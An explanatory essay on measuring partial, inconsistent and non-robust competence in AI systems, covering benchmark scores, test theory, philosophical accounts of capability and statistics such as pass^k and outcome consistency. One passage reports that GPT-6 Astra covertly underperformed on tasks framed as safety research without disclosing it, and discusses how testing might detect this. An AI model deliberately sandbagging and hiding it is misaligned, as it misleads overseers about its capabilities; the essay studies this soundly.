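# Measuring partial and non-robust competence in AI systems

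## What a benchmark score leaves out

An AI system has partial competence at a task when it can do only some of what the task requires. Its competence is non-robust when success depends on details that should not matter, such as the wording of a question. Both conditions are common and hard to see in published test results, which usually reduce a system's record on a test to a single percentage.

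The percentage comes from a benchmark, which is a shared set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that developers and researchers use to compare systems. Each task is called an item. In MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, an item is a multiple-choice question with an answer key. Other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, test agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take many steps on their own. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that SWE-bench items are real issues from software repositories. Automated tests decide whether the agent's proposed change to the code passes. Accuracy is the share of items that a system gets right.

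An evaluator typically produces a benchmark's headline score by giving the system each item once, in the benchmark makers' wording, and averaging the results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) notes that most papers on agents report a score from a single run per task. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) points out that each benchmark question normally has only one phrasing, designed by hand. The score therefore reflects only one of the many answers the system might have given to each item, and only one of the many ways the item might have been worded. Official guidance has begun to reflect this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to run several trials per item. Its *Best Practice* (2026) describes summary statistics such as mean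 accuracy as useful for headline comparisons but insufficient on their own.

### Four systems that score 60

Four imaginary systems show what can lie behind the same number. Each takes a benchmark of 100 tasks.

System A solves the same 60 tasks on every run and fails the other 40. System B has a 60% chance of solving each task on each run. System C always solves 60 tasks in their original wording, but when somebody rewords the tasks without changing what they require, it solves only 30 of those 60 and none of the rest. System D completes 60% of the steps of every task and finishes none of them.

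The table shows how many tasks each system would solve under different tests, assuming that rewording does not affect A, B or D.

| System | One run, original wording | Solved in all of five runs | Solved in some of five runs | Solved in none of five runs | One run, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| B | about 60 | about 8 | about 91 | about 1 | about 60 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
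| D | 0 (score of 60 with credit for steps) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 (score of 60 with credit for steps) |

A has partial mastery, meaning it has only some of the skills the domain requires, or has them only up to some level of difficulty. B is inconsistent, and C lacks robustness. D shows partial completion, which describes how far the system gets within one task rather than how many tasks it can do.

Inconsistency and lack of robustness are easy to confuse, since in both cases a system that succeeded yesterday may fail today. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by what changes between runs. Consistency concerns repeated runs under identical conditions, and robustness concerns what happens when conditions shift. By that definition C is perfectly consistent, so rerunning the original test would never expose its weakness. B's inconsistency,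 however, can be mistaken for a lack of robustness. If B takes each task once in the original wording and once reworded, about 48 of the 100 results will change by chance alone, and an evaluator who had not repeated the original runs might blame the wording.

For users, the differences between A and B matter more than their shared score. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents this contrast. It argues that failures on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks allow targeted mitigation, while failures that occur on different tasks each time do not. A's user can give the 40 bad tasks to a person, but B's user can't single out tasks this way because every task carries the same risk.

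That argument depends heavily on the failures being identifiable. Burden (2024) stresses in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that people evaluate a system to predict how it will do on new tasks. If A's 40 failures all involve, say, reading a table, the user can avoid giving A new tasks that require it. If the failures have no visible pattern, the user has learned little beyond which of the 100 old tasks to avoid. Burden gives the example of a hypothetical chess program that beats the world champion and loses to an amateur. Its results might be perfectly repeatable, but a user would struggle to guess its next weak spot because the results don't fit any ordinary sense of which opponents are hard.

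B can be the better choice when answers are easy to check, because a user can rerun it until an answer passes. Within five attempts per task, B will solve about 99 of the 100 tasks, while retrying does not help A. B loses this advantage when nobody can check the answers or when a failed attempt does damage.

C's usefulness depends on who writes the requests. If a company put every request into a fixed template in the benchmark's style, C would behave just like A. Members of the public typing in their own words would get performance closer to 30, and they couldn't tell that from the published score.

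D's score depends on how much credit the marking rule gives for unfinished work. Sixty percent of a literature review may save a researcher several days, but 60% of a database migration may be worse than none. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses a rule fixed before any run to turn each task's criteria into a score between 0 and 1, then applies a task-specific threshold to decide whether the agent passes. Under such a scheme, D's average score is 60%, but the same work gives it a pass rate of 0% if the threshold is full completion and 100% if the threshold is one half.

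Real systems mix these patterns, but repeated runs can show which one dominates. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested a computer-use agent built on the model Astra at a low effort setting. It ran the agent five times on 50 tasks, changing only the random seed. The agent earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none, for an average success rate of 87.2%. If every task had an 87.2% chance of success, only about 25 would have succeeded in all five runs, so this agent resembles A far more than B. It also slightly resembles D, because its best of five runs on the six tasks it never finished earned about 30% partial credit on average.

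A benchmark's overall score can stay steady while results on individual tests change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent based on GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, five times on 32 test points, each pairing a scenario with a type of user. The agent passed 15 points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality index barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.94 around a mean of 67.28 on a 100-point scale. The index includes components other than passing or failing, which may have steadied it. The researchers also chose this model partly because it was unstable enough to expose variance, so mixed results on half the points are probably not typical. A model's best score on a single task can also leave out much weaker runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Opus and Qwen had the same best score, 0.80, on a task of processing an expense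 claim, but Qwen scored only 0.10 on another of its three runs.

### What averaging assumes

The practice of adding up right answers has a theory behind it, though evaluators of AI seldom mention it. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century for testing people, treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error:

observed score = true score + error, where the error has a mean of zero.

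"True score" has a narrower meaning than the name suggests. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* (van der Ark, Emons and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one person's expected score over repeated administrations of the test under identical circumstances. Error is the difference between a particular result and that expected score, so its mean is zero by definition, not as an empirical finding about people.

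Jo and Wilson argue that nearly all current AI benchmarks implicitly rely on this theory. These benchmarks treat each item's result as a true value plus noise, and the average over items as the system's capability. The theory works well for B, which might score 55 on one run and 64 on the next, but whose average over many runs will settle at 60. A is simpler still because its error on the benchmark is always zero.

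The reasoning fails for C. C would score 60 on each of a thousand runs in the original wording and 30 on each of a thousand runs in the new wording, so its true score is 60 for the first wording and 30 for the second, with no error in either. An evaluator who reports 60 as C's general accuracy at these tasks treats the effect of wording as error, as though favorable and unfavorable phrasings would cancel out. But the original wording raises the score by the same amount on every run, so repeating the test only makes the evaluator more confident in a figure that holds for one wording.

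Jo and Wilson make the problem explicit by adding a term to the equation for a single item *i*:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed result, θᵢ the system's underlying score on the item, εᵢ random noise, and s(xᵢ) the shift caused by the phrasing xᵢ. An average over items recovers the underlying capability only if the shifts average to zero across the natural phrasings of each question and the benchmark samples those phrasings independently. Neither condition is easy to meet with one phrasing per item. The items usually come from the same people or production process, so they share a style. If that style happens to suit a system, it can raise the system's results on many items.

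As a remedy, Jo and Wilson favor writing several phrasings of each question and averaging over those too. They concede that nobody knows the true distribution of phrasings, so the evaluator's choice of phrasings is still an assumption. For example, averaging C's two results gives 45, which means little unless users write in the two styles equally often.

A simple total can still be useful. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, defend it against colleagues who would replace it with more elaborate statistical models. They show that people with higher totals have more of the tested ability on average if three conditions hold: a single ability drives the answers to all the items, more of that ability never lowers the chance of a right answer, and the answers are independent of one another once ability is held constant.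 The total can then put test-takers in order without further modeling. Where these conditions hold, it is reasonable to rank AI systems by accuracy on a common set of items. This ranking does not distinguish between A, B and C, which have the same total.

### Uncertainty from having few items

Evaluators sometimes print an error bar beside an accuracy score. It usually measures sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing a system on a limited number of items, and does not cover the problems above. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and recommends reporting the standard error of each score. For a share *p* of right answers on *n* independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a system gets 60 out of 100 items right, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points,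 which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%.

A and C receive exactly this error bar, and B receives nearly the same one, because the calculation uses only the number of right answers. But the sources of the uncertainty are quite different. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides it into prediction noise, which arises because a system may answer the same question differently next time, and data noise, which arises from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. The two variances add up to the total, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 per item for both A and B. A's variance is all data noise, since each task is either a certain success or a certain failure, and only new items can narrow the estimate. Because B's variance is all prediction noise, rerunning the old items narrows the estimate just as effectively as adding new ones.

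NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the agency's statistical guidance, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. In an example from real data, a group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of problems from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, and more of the variation was between questions. When the models judged whether arguments were logically valid, their results on the same question were less consistent, and results varied less from question to question.

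Prediction noise is large enough to affect published comparisons, which often report improvements of two or three percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run an evaluator selected.

More runs will reduce that noise and more items will reduce sampling error, but neither will reduce the effect of wording. If C's benchmark grew to 10,000 tasks of the same kind, its interval would shrink to about 59 to 61, but a reworded version would still produce a score near 30. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows in simulations that when error bars ignore the choice of prompt, they miss the correct value more often as the number of items grows,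 because the interval narrows while the error from the prompt stays the same size.

How much this matters in practice varies, and C, which loses half its successes, is an extreme case chosen for clarity. When Messing tried four prompts on MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Those prompts changed the instructions around each question but not the question itself, so they were a milder test than the one C fails.

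## What it means to have a capability to some degree

System C solves 60 tasks in one wording and 30 in another, and neither result establishes what it can do. A capability is what a system would reliably do under stated conditions, so a claim about capability covers runs and test items that don't yet exist. Test results are evidence for such a claim, but they can understate or overstate the capability.

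### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence was a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance was the use of that knowledge in actual situations. A tired speaker may lose track of a long sentence and end it ungrammatically without having forgotten any grammar. Cognitive scientists have since applied the distinction to many other abilities, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone extended it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Firestone argues that when a person and a machine take the same test, the test may limit one of them for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured, so a difference in scores does not necessarily show a difference in competence.

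In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to language models. They illustrate it with an invented character, Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. The prompt plays much the same role for a language model as the lighting does for Kevin. The sampling procedure, which picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes, also play this role. Researchers have raised models' scores by changing each of these without changing the model itself.

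Kevin could also do well without having the ability. He might have memorized these particular vases, or he might be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be more worn. Language models do both. McCoy and colleagues (2019), whom Harding and Sharadin cite, found that BERT did well on tests of logical inference largely by following crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on items where those rules gave the wrong answer. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 had memorized most of a standard dataset of causes and effects.

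The distinction is easy to abuse without a rule for which results count, because no one can refute defenders of a model who blame every failure on the test conditions, or critics who attribute every success to memorization.

### Success on condition of trying

Philosophers have long defined human abilities with a conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the standard form, in which a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. This explains how people keep abilities they are not using. A well-known problem is that a good golfer sometimes tries to make an easy putt and misses. The conditional is then false, yet the golfer can surely make such putts.

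Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional to machines and add a reliability requirement. Roughly, a model has a capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Their full version fixes a way of testing X. It then requires that, under at least one set of background conditions, this conditional holds reliably across test cases: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output aims at X, then the model succeeds at X.

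The way of testing X consists of a supply of test cases, called queries, and a standard for success. In a test of addition, a query is a pair of numbers such as 23 and 34. The same query can be given to the model as different inputs, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "Add 23 to 34". A prompting strategy is any procedure for turning queries into inputs.

That strategy belongs to the background conditions, along with the tokenizer, the sampling procedure and any surrounding software. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core mathematical function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each possible next token. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test may as well count as part of the model, and that adding very elaborate software around a model creates a new model.

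"Reliably" means that the model has to succeed across a range of suitable queries. Harding and Sharadin illustrate why with an imaginary program, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could by luck give any answer that a real model gives, but it has almost no capabilities. They set no minimum success rate because the right one depends on the capability. A single success at producing hate speech, for example, may be cause for concern.

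"Tried" needs the most explanation, because it seems to attribute a will to the model. Harding and Sharadin replace it with a test of behavior. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the query changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it was adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but stay at 57 when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model following an instruction to output 57 whatever the question would also give the right answer. But it would still answer 57 when asked for 24 + 34, so its right answer would not count as an attempt at addition.

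A model can attempt a task and fail. For example, a model that never carries when adding would answer 51 to 23 + 38 however the question was phrased, and its wrong answers would change with the numbers. Its failed attempts at addition are evidence that it lacks the capability, but an output that wasn't an attempt would not be evidence either way.

The resulting procedure is to run the queries under several sets of background conditions, discard outputs that fail the test for trying, and measure success on the rest. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions.

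Separating attempts from successes helps explain why different interventions change scores. Harding and Sharadin suggest that putting worked examples in a prompt often helps by getting the model to attempt the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success when it makes the attempt. Training on human preferences, which developers use to discourage harmful answers, mostly makes a model attempt harmful tasks less often. The capability remains, and the right prompt or a little further training can bring it out again. A content filter that blocked every harmful output would also leave the capability in the model, although the model and filter together would lack it.

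Harding and Sharadin's analysis also affects how to compare models fairly. They would test each model under the conditions in which it does best, because a shared prompt may suit one model and confuse another, and the results would then mix competence with the effects of the prompt. They contrast this with HELM, an evaluation framework whose makers deliberately kept prompts the same across models and regarded prompts as part of how users behave. HELM's approach is reasonable for measuring what ordinary users will get. Comparing models at their best is fair only if the search for good prompts was equally thorough for each, but a developer may spend a month finding prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's.

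### Where degree comes in

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a system either has a capability or lacks it. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, builds degree into the account of ability. On this "success view", a person has an ability if, and only if, they succeed in a large enough share of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. Jaster calls that share the modal success rate and distinguishes it from the track record, which is the share of successes among actual attempts. A darts player who has hit the bull's-eye on all three of their throws has a perfect track record but very likely a much lower modal success rate. A benchmark score is a track record that evaluators use to estimate the modal success rate.

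On this view, degree can enter through the success rate, the range of situations that count as relevant, and the success rate someone requires before agreeing that the ability is present at all. The range matters because succeeding in 90% of easy conditions is less of an ability than succeeding in 90% of all conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related distinction, due to the philosopher Simon Kittle, between global abilities, which a person can exercise in many circumstances, and local ones, which need special circumstances. In its example, a tennis player who can serve only in light wind, on a good court and without distractions has a local ability.

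Whether a model can do a job depends on its accuracy on each kind of input, how often it receives each kind, and the accuracy the user requires. For example, a model might transcribe handwritten forms correctly 98% of the time from clean scans and 70% of the time from phone photographs. An archive that scans everything would get 98% accuracy, while an insurer whose customers send scans and photographs equally often would get 84%. The model can do only the archive's job if both require 95%, but it can do both jobs if they require 80%.

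Jaster adds that abilities also vary in what the person achieves. Two pianists may both get through a piece every time, one beautifully and the other badly. To combine reliability with quality, Jaster offers a simple formula:

SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

R is the share of relevant situations in which the agent performs the action at all, and A is the average quality across all relevant situations, counting those without a performance as zero. The weights m and n express how much each matters in the context. If one agent finishes a report in 90% of cases at a quality of 0.5, and a second finishes in 60% of cases at a quality of 0.9, their values of R are 0.9 and 0.6, and their values of A are 0.45 and 0.54. With equal weights of one half, the first agent scores 0.675 and the second 0.570. With weights of 0.2 on reliability and 0.8 on quality, the first scores 0.540 and the second 0.552. Jaster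 presents the formula as a toy model and does not suggest that people calculate this way. It shows that even with exact measurements, there may be no single answer to which agent is more capable, because the ranking can depend on the weights.

Harding and Sharadin mention that the difficulty of bringing out a capability could also come in degrees. If a small amount of extra training makes a model succeed, they regard this as indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability, and the computation required could measure how difficult it was to bring out.

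### Hard cases

Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 problems with one particular prompt and 20 with each of 19 others. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, it has the capability, provided that its outputs under the good prompt are real attempts. This condition excludes cheating, such as using a prompt that contains the answers. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a capability as present when average performance over a range of queries and prompts stays well above a baseline and survives minor rewording. Their definition suggests that this model lacks the capability, since its average across the 20 prompts is just under 24%.

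As with system C, which verdict is more useful depends on who writes the prompts. If the capability is dangerous, Harding and Sharadin's verdict is safer to rely on, because one person who finds the prompt can share it with others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's terms, the model has the ability, but only a very local one.

A lucky guesser poses the opposite difficulty, because they succeed without having the capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a person who rolls a six with a fair die was, in a simple sense, able to roll a six, but in another sense was not, because they had no control over the result. The philosopher Mandelkern describes this as a conflict between two natural ideas: that doing something shows one is able to do it, and that ability requires control. The second idea is usually the relevant one for evaluating AI, since people want to know what will happen next time.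 On Jaster's view, a guesser on a lucky streak has a good track record but a poor modal success rate. Harding and Sharadin's test can identify the guesser even while the guesses are still correct, because a guesser's answers are unrelated to changes in the question.

Luck is more of a problem when evaluators look for a model's best conditions. A system that guesses at five yes-or-no questions will get them all right one time in 32. An evaluator who tries 100 prompts on those five questions should expect about three perfect scores from guessing alone, and any one of them would seem to satisfy a definition that requires only one good set of conditions. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

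Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model's score can depend on the test conditions. The benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, so it reflects how efficiently the model plays as well as whether it finishes. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

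The setup, or harness, is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how the harness can affect a score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organization that runs the benchmark, reports a similar comparison on its semi-private games.

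| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Under Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the harness is a background condition, and the higher figure is better evidence of what the model can do. The adapted setup does not appear to be cheating, since it only gives the model access to its own earlier thoughts. Letting a model write and run code would be a larger change. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra that way, and describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

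But the lower figure isn't simply a measurement error. The standard setup provides all the information needed to solve each game and carries forward any notes the model chooses to keep. A model that was very good at choosing what to write down might score nearly as well after losing its private reasoning. Some of GPT-6.2 Astra's missing 30 points may reflect a real weakness at taking notes, which is a different competence from working out a game. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these plain conditions, which amounts to demanding success in a wider range of circumstances.

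GPT-6 Astra also seems to succeed across a wider range of reasoning settings in the adapted harness than in the standard one. Across six settings for how much reasoning evaluators allowed, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one. Reporting only the best score for each harness would hide how little success in the adapted harness depends on this setting. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both harnesses, so developers can look up the conditions closest to their own product.

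Sometimes a model does poor work even though it has the capability and the conditions are suitable. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some tasks when they were framed as safety research, and did not disclose that it was doing so. An evaluator who saw only the poor work would underestimate the model's competence. Under Harding and Sharadin's conditional, output that does not aim at the task is not evidence of inability. Their behavioral test could help detect this kind of underperformance, because the stated purpose is an irrelevant detail if the work itself is the same, so changing it should not change the results. However, the evaluator would have to think of varying the purpose, and a change in results would not show whether the model was holding back or confused.

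### Whether a model can try

That last ambiguity is part of a wider objection. Trying to do something implies having intentions, and it is controversial whether language models have any. Harding and Sharadin reply that their account does not depend on the word "try." They say it requires only that "it was adding" predicts a model's outputs better than "it was repeating a number from the prompt" does, which can be tested without a theory of machine minds. Harding and Sharadin concede that behavior cannot separate two aims that would produce the same outputs in every condition, and that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, which leaves no irrelevant details to vary. They suggest that researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings in such cases.

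System C shows a further problem with the test. Because the wording is irrelevant, the 30 successes that C loses after rewording fail the test for trying, and the evaluator discards them. If C gives the same wrong answers to the other 40 tasks in both wordings, those remain as failed attempts, and C succeeds in 30 of 70 attempts, or 43%. If its wrong answers also change with the wording, the evaluator discards those too, and C succeeds in 30 of 30. Applied strictly, the test can therefore give a fragile system a perfect score by treating its fragility as a lack of effort. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this. They warn against drawing conclusions about capability when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, and they recommend measuring how often it tries. An evaluator can avoid misleading readers by reporting both figures, 30 attempts on 100 tasks and 30 successes in those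 30 attempts. Whether failure after rewording counts against competence itself is a separate dispute.

It is also hard to say whether a model has a capability if it can never try to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts the philosopher Keith Lehrer's case of a person with a pathological aversion to small red candies. The person would take one if they chose to, but they cannot bring themselves to make that choice, so they seem unable to take one. Perfect safety training would put a model in the same position. No prompt could get it to attempt hate speech, and most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

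Harding and Sharadin respond by adding a condition from work on human ability, that some action practically available to the agent would lead to success. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability the model assigns to outputs of the right kind. Jaster discusses a similar case, a coma patient who cannot form the intention to raise an arm, and requires that the person intend to act in some of the relevant situations. Otherwise the success rate is zero divided by zero, and no ability follows. On Jaster's account, whether the perfectly trained model has the ability depends on which situations are relevant. It lacks the ability if its safety training stays in place in all of them, but may have it if they include some in which somebody has retrained it.

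Jaster also objects to using "trying" at all. If trying is an action, a full account of ability has to explain the ability to try, then the ability to try to try, and so on without end. Jaster therefore relies on intentions, which are not actions. Harding and Sharadin seem to avoid this regress differently, since they use "trying" to explain an output and not to describe a separate act that comes before it.

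### Who sets the conditions and the threshold

If an ability depends on the relevant circumstances, whoever chooses them can influence whether a system counts as having it. A developer would prefer the harness in which its model scores 100%, and a rival would prefer the one in which it scores 70.3%. Jaster accepts that which circumstances are relevant depends on the context of the claim, and regards this as a fact about how people talk about ability. Harding and Sharadin offer the more practical standard of matching the test to the setting where people will use the model. Kevin could earn a living at an auction house that handled only vases he had memorized. That employer could ignore how he does with other vases, but a museum would have to take them into account.

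This standard works less well for a general-purpose model, whose future uses nobody can list. It also leaves open how far an evaluator may go in arranging favorable conditions. Balasubramanian and colleagues raised a small model, Qwen1.5-7B, from 8.0% to 20.1% on a mathematics benchmark without training it. They extracted a pattern of internal activity from a larger model in the same family, converted it to fit the smaller one, and added it while the smaller model worked. They regard the gain as evidence of a latent capability, one that a model already has and that steering or prompting can bring out. Others might say that the larger model supplied part of the competence, or that the altered system was a new model. If the boundary of a model is largely a convention, some of these disputes will have no factual answer, although the system the researchers built did score 20.1%.

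The success threshold can look equally arbitrary. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capability separately for each task. It classes a model as incapable of a task if the model's chance of success is below about 0.023, a bound derived from seeing no successes in 128 attempts. It classes the model as capable at 0.125 or above, because a model with that chance can expect one success in eight attempts, and as transitional in between. The upper threshold depends on how many attempts the paper assumes a user can make. With 16 attempts it would be 0.0625, and a model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time would move from transitional to capable without any change in the model itself.

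Wang and colleagues intend the upper threshold to exclude lucky guesses, and it probably does for their algebra problems, which have many possible answers. But on four-option multiple-choice questions, a model that guesses blindly succeeds 25% of the time and would count as capable. Thresholds can also make gradual improvement look sudden. In the researchers' example, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a five-step problem about 0.24% of the time, far below the lower threshold. If its success rate on each step rises to 70%, it completes the problem about 17% of the time and exceeds both thresholds.

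Once an evaluator has fixed the task, the conditions and the standard for success, a model's success rate is a matter of fact, not convention, and people can agree about it even if they disagree about the threshold for calling the model capable. Some thresholds are also better justified than others. A threshold at the level of guessing separates some sign of ability from none. People can check the reasoning behind a threshold based on the cost of mistakes. For example, if each success saves a company $10 and each failure costs it $90, using the model saves money only when it succeeds more than 90% of the time. If each failure costs only $10, the company can reasonably accept a model that succeeds 60% of the time.

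## Consistency across repeated attempts

A company that needs a system to succeed more than 90% of the time cannot tell from one run whether it does. It has to repeat tasks under the same conditions and see how often the outcome changes. Several statistics can summarize these runs, and the same system can look very different depending on which one is used.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

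Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k, read as "pass hat k", is the probability that all k succeed. Suppose a system has a probability p of solving a task on each run, and the runs are independent. All k runs then fail with probability (1 − p)^k and all succeed with probability p^k, so over a whole benchmark:

pass@k = mean over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = mean over tasks of p^k

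When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal ordinary accuracy. As k increases, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

Pass@k became popular in code generation, where automated tests can pick a working program out of several attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agent passes only if it leaves the company's database in the correct state. A customer asking for a refund normally gets one conversation, so an agent that handles the request correctly on four runs out of five will fail some customers.

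The two statistics easily distinguish system A, which always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, from system B, which has a 60% chance of solving each task. The measure in the last row of the table is defined below.

| Statistic | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| pass@5 | 0.600 | 0.990 |
| pass^5 | 0.600 | 0.078 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.04 |

B's figures are 1 − 0.4⁵ and 0.6⁵. An evaluator who knew only A's accuracy and raised 0.6 to the fifth power would get 0.078 for A as well. That result would be wrong, because the formula has to be applied to each task's success rate separately.

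That shortcut does give a lower limit for pass^k. At a given accuracy, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same chance of success, as with B. It is highest when the model always succeeds or always fails at each task, as with A, and it then equals accuracy. CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which ranks models as in-car assistants, gives Claude Opus 4.6 an accuracy of 0.67 and a pass^3 of 0.58. The limits for that accuracy are 0.30 and 0.67, so the model is closer to A than to B. GPT-5.2 has a slightly higher accuracy, 0.68, but a pass^3 of only 0.53. A user who gets one attempt would have little reason to prefer either model, but one who needs three successes in a row should prefer Opus.

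Evaluators don't know p and have to estimate these statistics from a limited number of runs. If a system succeeds on c of n runs, an unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.40. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 0.51, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

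Training can raise a model's accuracy while lowering its pass@k at large k. Earlier researchers had found this pattern after reinforcement learning, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it arose because training made success nearly certain on some problems and less likely on others. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 90% and lowers the other to 1%. Accuracy rises from 0.30 to about 0.46, but pass@10 falls from 0.97 to 0.55. This change is good for users who take the model's first answer and bad for those who can check ten.

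### Measuring consistency apart from success

A model can have a low pass^k because it is inconsistent or because it cannot do the tasks. Toloka, a company that sells data and evaluation services, tested 18 models in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. GPT-5.5 ranked first on routine business tasks, with a pass^5 of 52%. That figure alone does not show whether GPT-5.5 failed every run of the other 48% of tasks or succeeded on some runs.

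Rabanser and colleagues measure the repeatability of results with outcome consistency, which treats repeated failure as just as consistent as repeated success:

outcome consistency = mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if its outcome never changes and 0 if success and failure are equally likely. The score also equals twice the probability that two runs agree, minus 1. Two runs of B on the same task agree 52% of the time, so B scores 0.04.

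Outcome consistency counts two runs as agreeing if both passed or both failed, even if their answers differ. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that low outcome consistency would have exposed the problem with a New York City chatbot for businesses, which gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. But the chatbot would score a perfect 1 on that question, because all ten answers were wrong. An evaluator would have to compare the content of the answers to find the inconsistency.

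Estimating p from a few runs also makes a system look more consistent than it is. If a system succeeds on a task half the time, its true consistency is zero, but five runs can't split evenly into successes and failures, so the estimate is always above zero. If C is the true consistency and K the number of runs per task, the expected estimate is C + (1 − C)/K. For B with five runs, this is 0.04 + 0.96/5, or about 0.23, nearly six times the true value. An evaluator can remove the bias by multiplying the estimate by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1.

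Rabanser and colleagues do not make this correction in the paper or its appendices. On their online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, they explain that they want to describe the runs they observed, not estimate a hypothetical population. The correction would not change the ranking of agents that have had the same number of runs. It matters more to users, who care about future runs, and to anyone comparing studies that used different numbers of runs.

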